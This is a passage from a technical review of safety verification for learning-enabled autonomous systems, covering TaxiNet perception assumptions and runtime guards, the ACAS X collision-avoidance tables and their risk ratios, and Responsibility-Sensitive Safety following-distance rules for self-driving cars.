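Someone still has to think of dividing the images by light. The poor results that Fremont and colleagues found on cloudless afternoons would be hidden in the "bright" table, where errors within a run again count as independent. Their search found the shadow even though nobody had listed it as a condition, so a similar search is a sensible way to decide which tables to make.

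### What the network has to get right

All these tables rely on measured error rates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. A tool uses only the models of the controller and the aircraft to find which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption about perception, meaning that a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption.

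The example uses three zones instead of five. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and has turned more than about 12 degrees to the right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right, it exceeds 35 degrees. It has to turn left. The controller does this for three of the nine possible estimates:

- in the middle, turned right
- on the right, heading straight
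- on the right, turned right

In this position, TaxiNet may therefore be wrong about the distance or the heading, as long as it gives one of these three answers. Ordinary accuracy scores count the first two as errors, although they lead to the same command as the correct answer. Boeing has been using such conditions to work out what to require of the network, which is hard to specify for software that learns from examples.

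TaxiNet does not meet this requirement reliably. Based on the error rates counted from Boeing's images, it gives one of the three safe answers with probability 0.74. It is also not feasible to prove formally that a large network gives a safe answer for every picture a camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose checking the network's estimates against the assumption during operation and stopping the system at the first unsafe estimate.

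This guard needs only seven states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. PRISM confirmed that the guarded system never reaches a failure. However, the probability that the guard stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. At the measured error rates, the guard would stop the aircraft within the first two steps on nearly 8% of runs. The guarantee against failure holds whatever the error rates are, but higher error rates mean the aircraft can be used less often.

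The guard sees only the estimates, but it can detect an unsafe one because the model's aircraft starts in a known position and obeys every command exactly, so the commands alone determine where it is. The guard's seven states match the seven combinations of distance and heading that the aircraft can safely be in, so the guard in effect tracks the aircraft by counting its turns. A real aircraft on a wet taxiway with a crosswind would drift away from the tracked position, and the guard would not detect the drift. The method therefore removes the need to trust the camera only by relying on a perfect model of the aircraft.

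The alternative is to give the guard an independent source for the true position. The researchers mention other sensors but note that this information may be unavailable, which is why the system uses a camera.

### Moving to another airport

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with perception in conditions that differ from those in the original images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build an interval MDP from the measured error rates and compute its worst case, much as Schnitzer and colleagues did for the cargo drone. They then collect data in the new setting and estimate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the original intervals.

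For TaxiNet, the old interval for the rate of mistaking "straight" for "left" runs from 0.293 to 0.315. Suppose an operator takes 1,000 pictures of an aircraft heading straight at a new airport, and TaxiNet makes this error in 450 of them. The new rate is then almost certainly outside the interval, and the old guarantee no longer applies. If TaxiNet makes the error in 300 of them, the probability that the true rate is inside the interval is only a little over one half, because 1,000 pictures are too few to estimate the rate that precisely. A narrow interval makes the guarantee stronger but harder to carry over to a new airport.

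Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, neither of which was taxiing. In one, an agent had to reach a target it could locate only roughly. In four tests under the original conditions, the agent always succeeded, and the method gave a confidence between 0.65 and 0.78 that the old model still held. In ten tests with a large added error, the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs, and the confidence was 0.0000 every time. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not say for certain whether those conditions were still within the model. Smaller shifts would probably interest an operator most, since a problem that makes half the runs fail is usually obvious without a statistical test.

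The confidence is also a median over all positions. The researchers chose the median because positions with little data would otherwise lower the result. But a median hides a problem confined to a few positions. If the model included the position along the runway, a crossing that affected 7.5% of the runway could ruin TaxiNet's estimates there without changing the median. The theorem behind the guarantee covers every position, so it does not support a claim based on the median.

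The computed risk also depends on the grid. In one test, the same agent had a guaranteed probability of success of 0.036 with squares one unit wide and 0.9998 with squares half as wide. TaxiNet's 15 combinations of distance and heading are coarse by comparison, so some of its computed risk may come from the grid.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes another approach, replacing the camera with a learned model that generates varied images for each position. On an aircraft taxiing task, the researchers checked whether the perception network gives similar estimates for generated and real test images, but they ran the verification only on an emergency braking system for cars. Comparing the estimates can show that the generated images match the conditions in the image collection, but it gives no evidence about an airport missing from that collection.

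### Steering with doubtful estimates

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. If Boeing changes the controller, the aircraft will spend more time in some positions and less in others, but TaxiNet's error rate in each position stays the same, so a table of error rates with one row per position remains valid. If the aircraft moves to a darker airport, the error rates change and the table is wrong.

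Some methods cannot guarantee their results even when only the controller changes. *Conformal* methods make a network return a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, say 95%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this idea to a simulated taxiing task with 15 positions. But the 95% is an average over the positions in the data, as Scarbro and Mangal point out for such methods in general. A new controller can lead the aircraft into the harder positions more often, and the set may then contain the true answer less than 95% of the time.

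Scarbro and Mangal use an interval for each error rate and build a guard that blocks dangerous commands. The guard tracks where the aircraft might be, given its past commands, TaxiNet's estimates and every error rate in the intervals. It allows a command only if the command is safe with at least a chosen probability in all of these cases.

For example, suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be heading straight or turned left, and TaxiNet reports "straight". Based on the counted error rates, the probability that the aircraft is actually turned left is 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.675) = 0.06. If it is, another left turn would take it past 35 degrees. A guard that requires 93% safety would therefore allow a left turn. With 95% intervals around both rates, the probability could be as high as 0.073, so the guard would block the turn.

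They tested the method on four tasks, including one based on TaxiNet, and report that it and its variants made the systems safer than existing guards did. The method takes a lot of computation, and the version with a guarantee does not scale to their largest models. A version based on sampling needs less computation and scales to those models, but it has no such guarantee.

The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and holds only if the error rates during operation lie inside the intervals. Those intervals are narrow because they come from the thousands of original images. The overall heading accuracy of 69.99% has a margin of less than one percentage point, but accuracy differs by 37 points between the bright and dark images. Intervals wide enough to cover both would make the guard block many harmless commands. An operator could use a light meter to switch between separate intervals for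 day and night, but that would not help with a runway crossing or with the aircraft's own shadow in the afternoon.

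## Collision warnings in different airspaces

TaxiNet's error rates changed with the light and the runway. Similarly, a collision warning system's performance depends on the traffic around it. Airliners have carried such systems for decades, and American and European regulators have now approved the FAA's Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), whose advice comes from an MDP.

Collision warning systems are the last of three layers of protection. Flight rules assign eastbound and westbound aircraft to different altitudes, controllers keep aircraft apart, and the warning system acts in the final minute if both have failed. The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and picks the mildest climb or descent that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that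 TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and that a small change to one rule can alter the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. The newer system, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers.

### From costs to a table

The MDP describes an encounter between the "ownship", which carries the system, and an "intruder". In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a state records the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the current advisory and the time until the two are close horizontally. The actions are to issue an advisory to the pilot, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or to issue none. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay.

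A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. As in the toy drone's calculation, the computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass and stores the expected penalty for every action in every state.

Suppose a near miss carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. Ten seconds before passing, the two aircraft are at almost the same height, and an alert would cut the probability of a near miss from 0.10 to 0.02. The expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 with an alert and 0.10 without one, so alerting is better. Ten seconds earlier, an alert would have cut the probability to 0.001, for an expected penalty of 0.011. But at that point the intruder had a 90% chance of drifting to a harmless height and only a 10% chance of ending up in the dangerous state just described. The expected penalty for waiting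 is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so the system waits.

Waiting doubles the probability of a near miss, from 0.001 to 0.002, and spares the pilot nine alerts out of ten. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.0001, the system would issue the alert at once. The penalties therefore reflect a judgement about acceptable risk, although nobody can read a probability limit from them. The designers spent 15 months alternately running simulations and adjusting the logic before they were satisfied with the balance.

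In flight, the system looks up the cost of each action and recommends the one with the lowest cost. Because its sensors are imperfect, it assigns a probability to each state it might be in and weights their costs by those probabilities. It also adds costs that the MDP leaves out, for example to discourage advice to descend near the ground.

Other versions of ACAS need different tables. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven state variables for the part of the system that advises turns, and five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

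### The risk ratio

Regulators and designers measure the safety of the finished system by its risk ratio:

`risk ratio = P(near miss with the system) / P(near miss without it)`

A near miss here means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Counting near misses rather than collisions lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one near miss in ten is an actual collision.

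Suppose a simulator runs the same 100,000 encounters twice, and 500 end in a near miss without the system and 60 with it. The risk ratio is 60/500 = 0.12. Of those 60, perhaps 50 are near misses that the system failed to prevent, and 10 are new ones that it caused by moving an aircraft out of a safe path. The ratio counts both kinds equally, though a regulator may find the second much harder to accept.

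For crewed aircraft, the long-standing risk ratio limits of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are 0.18 if the intruder has no collision avoidance system, 0.32 if it has one but its pilot does not respond, and 0.04 if both pilots respond. For small drones, the standards body ASTM sets limits of 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that do not. Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS divides the risk by about 8 when one aircraft has it and by about 62 when both do, or ratios of 0.125 and 0.016.

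ICAO's ratio measures only the logic that chooses the advice. It excludes equipment failures and the possibility that a pilot sees the intruder through the window after an alert.

### Encounter models

The risk ratio depends on which encounters the simulator runs. An encounter model is a probability distribution over encounters, and it serves the same purpose as the weather distribution for the cargo drone and the Scenic program for TaxiNet. The encounter models that preceded ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

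To build such a model, researchers extract the encounters from radar tracks and fit two Bayesian networks to them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities based on the values of the variables pointing to it. The first network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the second generates the changes from one time step to the next.

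A model of an airspace needs to capture how its variables depend on each other. Suppose half of all aircraft fly low, and 10% of the low ones and 80% of the high ones are fast. A Bayesian network draws the altitude first and then draws the speed from the distribution for that altitude, so 5% of its aircraft are both low and fast. A model that drew altitude and speed independently would make 22.5% of them low and fast, and would test the system on this rare kind of traffic far too often.

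When both aircraft are talking to air traffic control, the controller's instructions link their movements, so a "correlated" model generates their paths together. For aircraft that fly by sight without a controller, an "uncorrelated" model generates each path separately.

Near misses are rare even in simulated encounters, so plain sampling needs very many runs. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws dangerous encounters more often and gives each one less weight. If one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous and the simulator makes half of its encounters dangerous, each dangerous one counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a draw under plain sampling.

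### The same system in other traffic

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results for TCAS and a prototype of ACAS Xa on three sets of simulated encounters. The first set, LLCEM, comes from the American radar model for aircraft under air traffic control.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near-miss probability, TCAS | Near-miss probability, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
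|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 0.00022 | 0.00017 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 0.00044 | 0.00036 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 54% |

The same software has a near-miss probability more than 100 times higher in the third set than in the first. Some of that gap may reflect how the researchers selected the encounters, since including many hard cases raises any system's near-miss probability. ACAS Xa performs better in all three sets, but anyone who quotes its advantage as 17% or 54% should say which set the figure comes from.

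The mix of aircraft also changes the ratio. The TCAS ratio is 0.016 for near misses between two equipped aircraft and 0.125 for the rest. If 90% of the near misses that would happen without TCAS involve two equipped aircraft, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.027. If only 10% do, it is 0.114, about four times as high. TCAS also cannot detect an intruder without a transponder, the radio that answers its signals. If gliders without transponders account for a tenth of the near misses, the ratio cannot fall below 0.1 however good the advice is.

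Results from one country may not hold in another. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs European research on air traffic management, covered the development of a separate framework for judging whether ACAS Xa is acceptable in Europe.

Researchers have also built models for particular kinds of aircraft, including air ambulance helicopters, gliders, balloons and small drones. Models of crewed aircraft are based on decades of radar observations, as *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) notes. When there are too few records of newer types, modellers use infrastructure maps or expert judgement. The method is weakest here, because it can produce a precise ratio from a guess about where drones will fly.

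### Proving when advice is safe

A simulation can miss a fault that none of its encounters trigger. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead proved that an advisory meeting certain conditions prevents every possible near miss, then checked the ACAS X table against those conditions.

For a simple example of such a condition, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight at each other, closing at 1,000 feet per second. The ownship must be at least 100 feet above the intruder before they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Its pilot hears "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which is 25 feet per second. The pilot flies level for 5 seconds, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity and reaches the required speed 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet take another 2.4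 seconds. Reaching 100 feet therefore takes about 10.6 seconds in all, during which the aircraft close by about 10,600 feet, so the advice is safe if it comes when they are more than about 11,100 feet apart.

The proved conditions cover far more than this one path, including cases where the pilot climbs harder than instructed or moves the wrong way before responding. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that no near miss is possible if the conditions hold.

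They do assume that the aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity relative to each other, that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, and that the pilot obeys each advisory within a stated delay. The check of the table also assumes that both positions are known perfectly.

The first version of the conditions required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. The ACAS X designers objected that this was too strict, because the system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues then added a second test for whether an advisory is "safeable", meaning that later advice can still prevent a near miss.

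The table for the thirteenth development version held scores for about 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance, angle and previous advice. A cluster of 480 processor cores took about eight days to check them. A combination counted as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the test and some other advice would have passed.

| Test | States checked | Counterexamples, depending on assumed delay and acceleration |
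|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Safeable by later advice | About 648 billion | 32 to 899 million |

The second test removed most of the false alarms and left at most 0.14% of the states as counterexamples. That share is not a probability of failure, because the table includes many states that aircraft seldom reach. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so some of the remaining counterexamples are harmless. The check covered only the points stored in the table, while the real system also interpolates between them.

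In one counterexample, the system causes a near miss. The ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally, and that distance shrinks by 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, the ownship climbs above the intruder while they are still far apart, and 20 seconds from the start they pass with 560 feet of vertical separation. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the ownship levels off 68 feet above its starting height while the intruder descends to 100 feet above that height, so they pass with only 32 feet of vertical separation.

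The first instruction made a safe situation dangerous, although later advice might still prevent a collision. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in its own simulations and was correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the designers. These counterexamples give the exact state, the bad advice and a better alternative, which is the kind of failure report Bakirtzis and colleagues hope for.

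### Searching for the likeliest near miss

Adaptive stress testing tests the actual software instead of a simplified model. Lee and colleagues put prototypes of ACAS Xa into a flight simulator and searched for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near miss. They looked for probable sequences because almost any system fails if the other pilot behaves strangely enough.

The random events are manoeuvres, drawn from the American encounter model, that the pilots make when they are not following an advisory. A search algorithm picks these manoeuvres and receives a score after each run. A near miss raises the score, a run without one lowers it according to how far apart the aircraft stayed, and each improbable manoeuvre also lowers it. The algorithm explores further along the sequences of manoeuvres that score well.

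The algorithm found a near miss in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The researchers chose starting situations likely to lead to a near miss, and the algorithm then searched for the worst plausible bad luck, so the figure of 18 in 100 does not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time.

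In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft swapped heights while a pilot was still reacting, so one aircraft began following an instruction to climb when it was already below the other. Other cases arose only when an aircraft turned sharply, or dived suddenly at another that was about to pass. The designers could have made the system alert earlier to guard against such dives, but pilots would have heard more unnecessary alerts.

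The three-aircraft searches found a fault in coordination. Equipped aircraft exchange messages in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same advice, so they gained no vertical separation. The development teams already knew this could happen and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

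The researchers also ran the two systems side by side in 2,700 encounters. They found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near miss and 39 in which only TCAS did. In some of the 28, ACAS X had alerted later than TCAS. This tendency to alert later also spares pilots unnecessary alerts. According to Lee and colleagues, these results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

Flight tests also led to changes. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems. It then spent nine months flying the system across the United States. After that trial, the team updated the logic for traffic alerts and adjusted the tracking software.

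### A good ratio in a dangerous sky

The risk ratio does not measure how many near misses would occur without the system. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, which is of the same order as the FAA's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. General aviation in the United States, which includes most small private aircraft, has about one per 4 million. If a new system had a risk ratio of 0.1 for small aircraft, and collisions fell in proportion to near misses, these aircraft would still have about one collision per 40 million hours, or 16 times the rate for jet airliners.

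Doubling the number of aircraft in a region roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. If nothing else changed, collisions would also quadruple, but the ratio would stay the same. A regulator who wants to limit deaths therefore also needs an absolute limit on collisions, and has to estimate how often encounters happen.

Although the ratio cannot show that an airspace is safe enough, it is still a sensible measure of the system itself. The system's designers do not control how many aircraft fly or how well controllers separate them, and the ratio lets the designers compare two versions of the system on the same encounters.

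### Pilots and intruders who do something else

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues excludes such behaviour. So do the simulations by Lee and colleagues, in which pilots obey each advisory perfectly after a delay of five seconds, or three seconds for later advisories. If the risk ratio is 0.1 when pilots obey, and pilots ignore one advisory in five and get no benefit from it, the effective ratio is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

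Aviation deals with this partly through procedure. Pilots must now prioritize the advisory over the controller's instructions, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they learn it is responding to an advisory. Automation can also shorten the delay. *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes specifications for connecting the system to the aircraft's flight guidance.

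*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the earlier assumption that the intruder holds its course, and models the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make their own decisions. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but its condition holds in fewer situations because it has to cover more behaviour by the intruder.

New types of aircraft are harder to deal with by proof or procedure. A delivery drone can hover, stop or rise vertically, and an encounter model fitted to aeroplanes would rarely generate such movements. The 500-foot distance used to define a near miss may also be too large for a drone the size of a suitcase, and researchers have proposed smaller distances for small drones.

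Evidence about a collision warning system continues to accumulate after approval. Every time TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it broadcasts a record that regulators and researchers can collect. If drones start causing strange alerts over a city, the records should show it, and the designers can compute a new table and upload it without rewriting the rules. This comes close to dynamic certification in practice. However, the records cover only encounters that produced an advisory, so investigators need other surveillance data to find encounters in which the system issued none.

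### Deployment in 2026

ICAO's council added ACAS Xa to the international standards on 7 March 2022 (*Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV*, 2022). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS, and explicitly excludes uncrewed aircraft. Operators do not have to switch to ACAS Xa. The two systems use the same coordination messages because they will operate in the same airspace for years.

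The gap in coverage is more urgent for helicopters. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, the first mid-air collision of a jet airliner in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS worked as intended and argue that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for rotorcraft. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation that replayed the geometry of the accident with several systems, of which only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision. One replayed accident is not enough to estimate a risk ratio, but it shows a context that TCAS did not cover.

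US politicians have responded with proposals for new equipment. A House bill introduced in February 2026 would direct the FAA to modernise collision avoidance and require it on selected aircraft and rotorcraft, according to a summary on congress.wiki (2026). In November, lawmakers from both parties agreed in principle on a narrower measure, which would require aircraft that already broadcast their position to carry a receiver for other aircraft's broadcasts, as Noëth (2026) reports in *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*. ACAS X can use those broadcasts to track an intruder, but a receiver alone does not tell the pilot whether to climb or descend.

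## Self-driving cars on different roads

Unlike an airliner, a self-driving car has no controller to keep other traffic away from it, and much of the time it is a few seconds from a possible collision. Engineers and regulators have stated the risk they will accept from such cars in two ways. One is a rule that the car must never cause a crash as long as other road users stay within stated limits. The other is a rate, such as one death per ten million hours of driving.

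### A duty of care in equations

The best-known rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS does not promise zero accidents, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and it could avoid that position only by staying parked. The law requires "reasonable care" from human drivers rather than perfection, and RSS is an attempt to define that standard mathematically. The car must allow for reasonable mistakes by others and must not cause an accident itself.

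RSS formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another. The first rule shows the method best.

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case the rule allows for, the front car suddenly brakes with deceleration b_f. The rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes with deceleration b_r.

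- During the response time, the rear car travels v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking, it travels another (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r).
- The front car travels v_f² / (2b_f) before it stops.

The rear car must stop behind the front car, so the gap at the start has to be at least

`d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)`

or zero if this comes out negative. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response, and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front. The rear car covers 31 metres before it brakes and 128 metres while braking from 32 m/s. The front car covers 56.25 metres. The safe gap is 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

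This covers one emergency, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction. While the gap is safe, there is no collision. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has ρ seconds in which it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it will not hit the front car before then. The same argument then applies again, and so on to the end of the trip. The car can also do the calculation separately for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

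The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 45 metres, and the rear car in the example hits it at about 34 km/h. A designer could prevent this collision by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but the gap would then have to be 159 metres. Even a gap of 102.75 metres is much longer than most drivers leave. With cars 5 metres long, that gap limits a lane to about 1,000 cars per hour, compared with 1,660 for drivers who keep a two-second gap.

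Choosing a value for b_f therefore sets the acceptable risk, even though b_f looks like a physical property of the brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values. A manufacturer can also shorten the required gap with better equipment. If the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of only 39 metres.

### Wet roads, slopes and worn brakes

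If the rear car can brake at 3 m/s² on a wet road and the front car at 6 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of 31 + 170.67 − 75 = 126.67 metres. A car that keeps its dry-road gap of 102.75 metres is about 24 metres too close. It can drop back, or both cars can slow to 26.2 m/s (94 km/h), at which the old gap is enough. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry patch while the rear car is on the wet part, the safe gap at 30 m/s rises to 145 metres.

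*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how badly such variation can undermine a fixed set of numbers. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the study. Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, and on how hard the car presses on the road. A downhill slope slightly reduces that pressure, and gravity also pulls the car forwards. On a 10% slope, the braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² in the dry-road example fall to about 3 and 7, and the safe gap grows to 137 metres. Curves also use up grip. If a car's tyres can supply 4 m/s² in total and it needs 2.4 to stay in the bend, only 3.2 is left for braking.

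The car's estimate of its own braking may also be poor, because brakes can overheat, get wet in a puddle or wear down. The front car may brake harder than is typical for its model if its owner has fitted new brakes or different tyres. A weather report is not enough to predict braking, which depends on the patch of road directly under each tyre during the emergency stop. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

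Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time. The table shows some of their results, with braking as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²).

| Rear car's braking | Gap if the front car brakes at 0.5–0.6 g | Gap if it brakes at 1 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 19 m | 72 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 79 m | 132 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 674 m | 727 m |

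The last column sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so the calculation has to allow for that car stopping instantly. A car that always kept a gap of 727 metres would be safe in all of these conditions, but it would be impractical on an ordinary road.

They also found a case that the formula gets wrong. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough when the front car has the stronger brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the front car is a loaded van that brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², both travelling at 30 m/s, then with the earlier response time and acceleration the formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the van's final position. But the rear car gains 3 metres on the van during the one-second response time and another 4.5 metres before it slows to the van's speed. Unless the gap is at least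 7.5 metres, it hits the van while both are still moving. The corrected equation of Koopman and colleagues includes this case.

They handle changing conditions by splitting the car's permitted conditions into small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might be "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph" and another "icy hill". Within each region the parameters have firm limits, so the proof holds and the gap can be as short as those limits allow. The car switches region as conditions change, and can switch in advance, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. A company could also begin with one very cautious region, at less than 20 km/h nearly everywhere, and add faster ones as it validates them, which is close to dynamic certification.

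The uncertainty remains as the probability that the car has picked the wrong region. A car that fails to detect ice may keep a distance of 72 metres when it needs 727. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the mathematics of switching to future work. I find it hard to see how to avoid the problem, because a proof can cover what happens on ice, but the car must rely on sensors and past data to determine whether it is on ice.

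Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated some of these objections in the original proposal. They allow different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, and have a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, which covers a front car that rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used on ACAS X, and proved that its rule for distances along the lane is safe and optimal. The researchers then compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes. When a check fails, it identifies a specific assumption, such as one about the rear car's braking, that a designer can then correct.

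Other researchers have extended the rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logical foundations, cites versions that deal with perception errors, swerving and early risk reduction. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as obligations and permissions, without equations of motion, so that its conclusions do not depend on how a particular car brakes. None of this work provides a way to determine how slippery the road ahead is.

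### Writing down the road and the other drivers

Regulators call the conditions in which a car is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has the manufacturer set the boundaries of this domain. The car must detect conditions that include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. It must also predict when it is about to leave its domain. At the boundary, it must warn any operator and stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

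Two manufacturers may mean different things by "light rain" or "urban road", so standards bodies have drawn up common vocabularies. One of these, ISO 34503 (2023), sorts conditions into scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities, mentions it among several options. The guidance also shows why the description matters for testing. A car whose domain includes junctions without traffic lights may have to turn across oncoming traffic, which a car limited to motorways may never need to do.

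The regulation's list of conditions to recognise does not include grip or slope, although the list is not exhaustive. Rain is a poor indicator of grip, since a road can be icy under a clear sky.

An ODD also does not specify how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the quantities that a safety model needs assumptions about in common situations, including other road users' speed, acceleration, braking and response time. It leaves the values to the people who apply it. One manufacturer could assume that the car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s² and keep a distance of 102.75 metres, while another assumes 6 m/s² and keeps 84 metres. A regulator who knows only that both follow the standard would not know that the second manufacturer's car drives about 19 metres closer to the car in front.

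The EU regulation does fix some values. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a certain threshold. For a car with seated and belted passengers, the threshold assumes braking at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds to respond and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), this gives

`16.7 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 = 1.64 seconds`.

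The car has to meet this requirement in all environmental conditions. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 3.03 seconds, so it fails. Driving more slowly does not help it pass, because the threshold also falls as the speed difference falls. The manufacturer would have to improve the tyres or brakes, add a swerve, or exclude such roads from the domain.

When a vehicle ahead brakes without having cut in, the regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. This closely resembles the RSS rule, but the regulation has no b_f to limit how hard the vehicle ahead can brake.

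### One death in ten million hours

Under the European Commission's regulation, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as a rate that "could be considered", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example.

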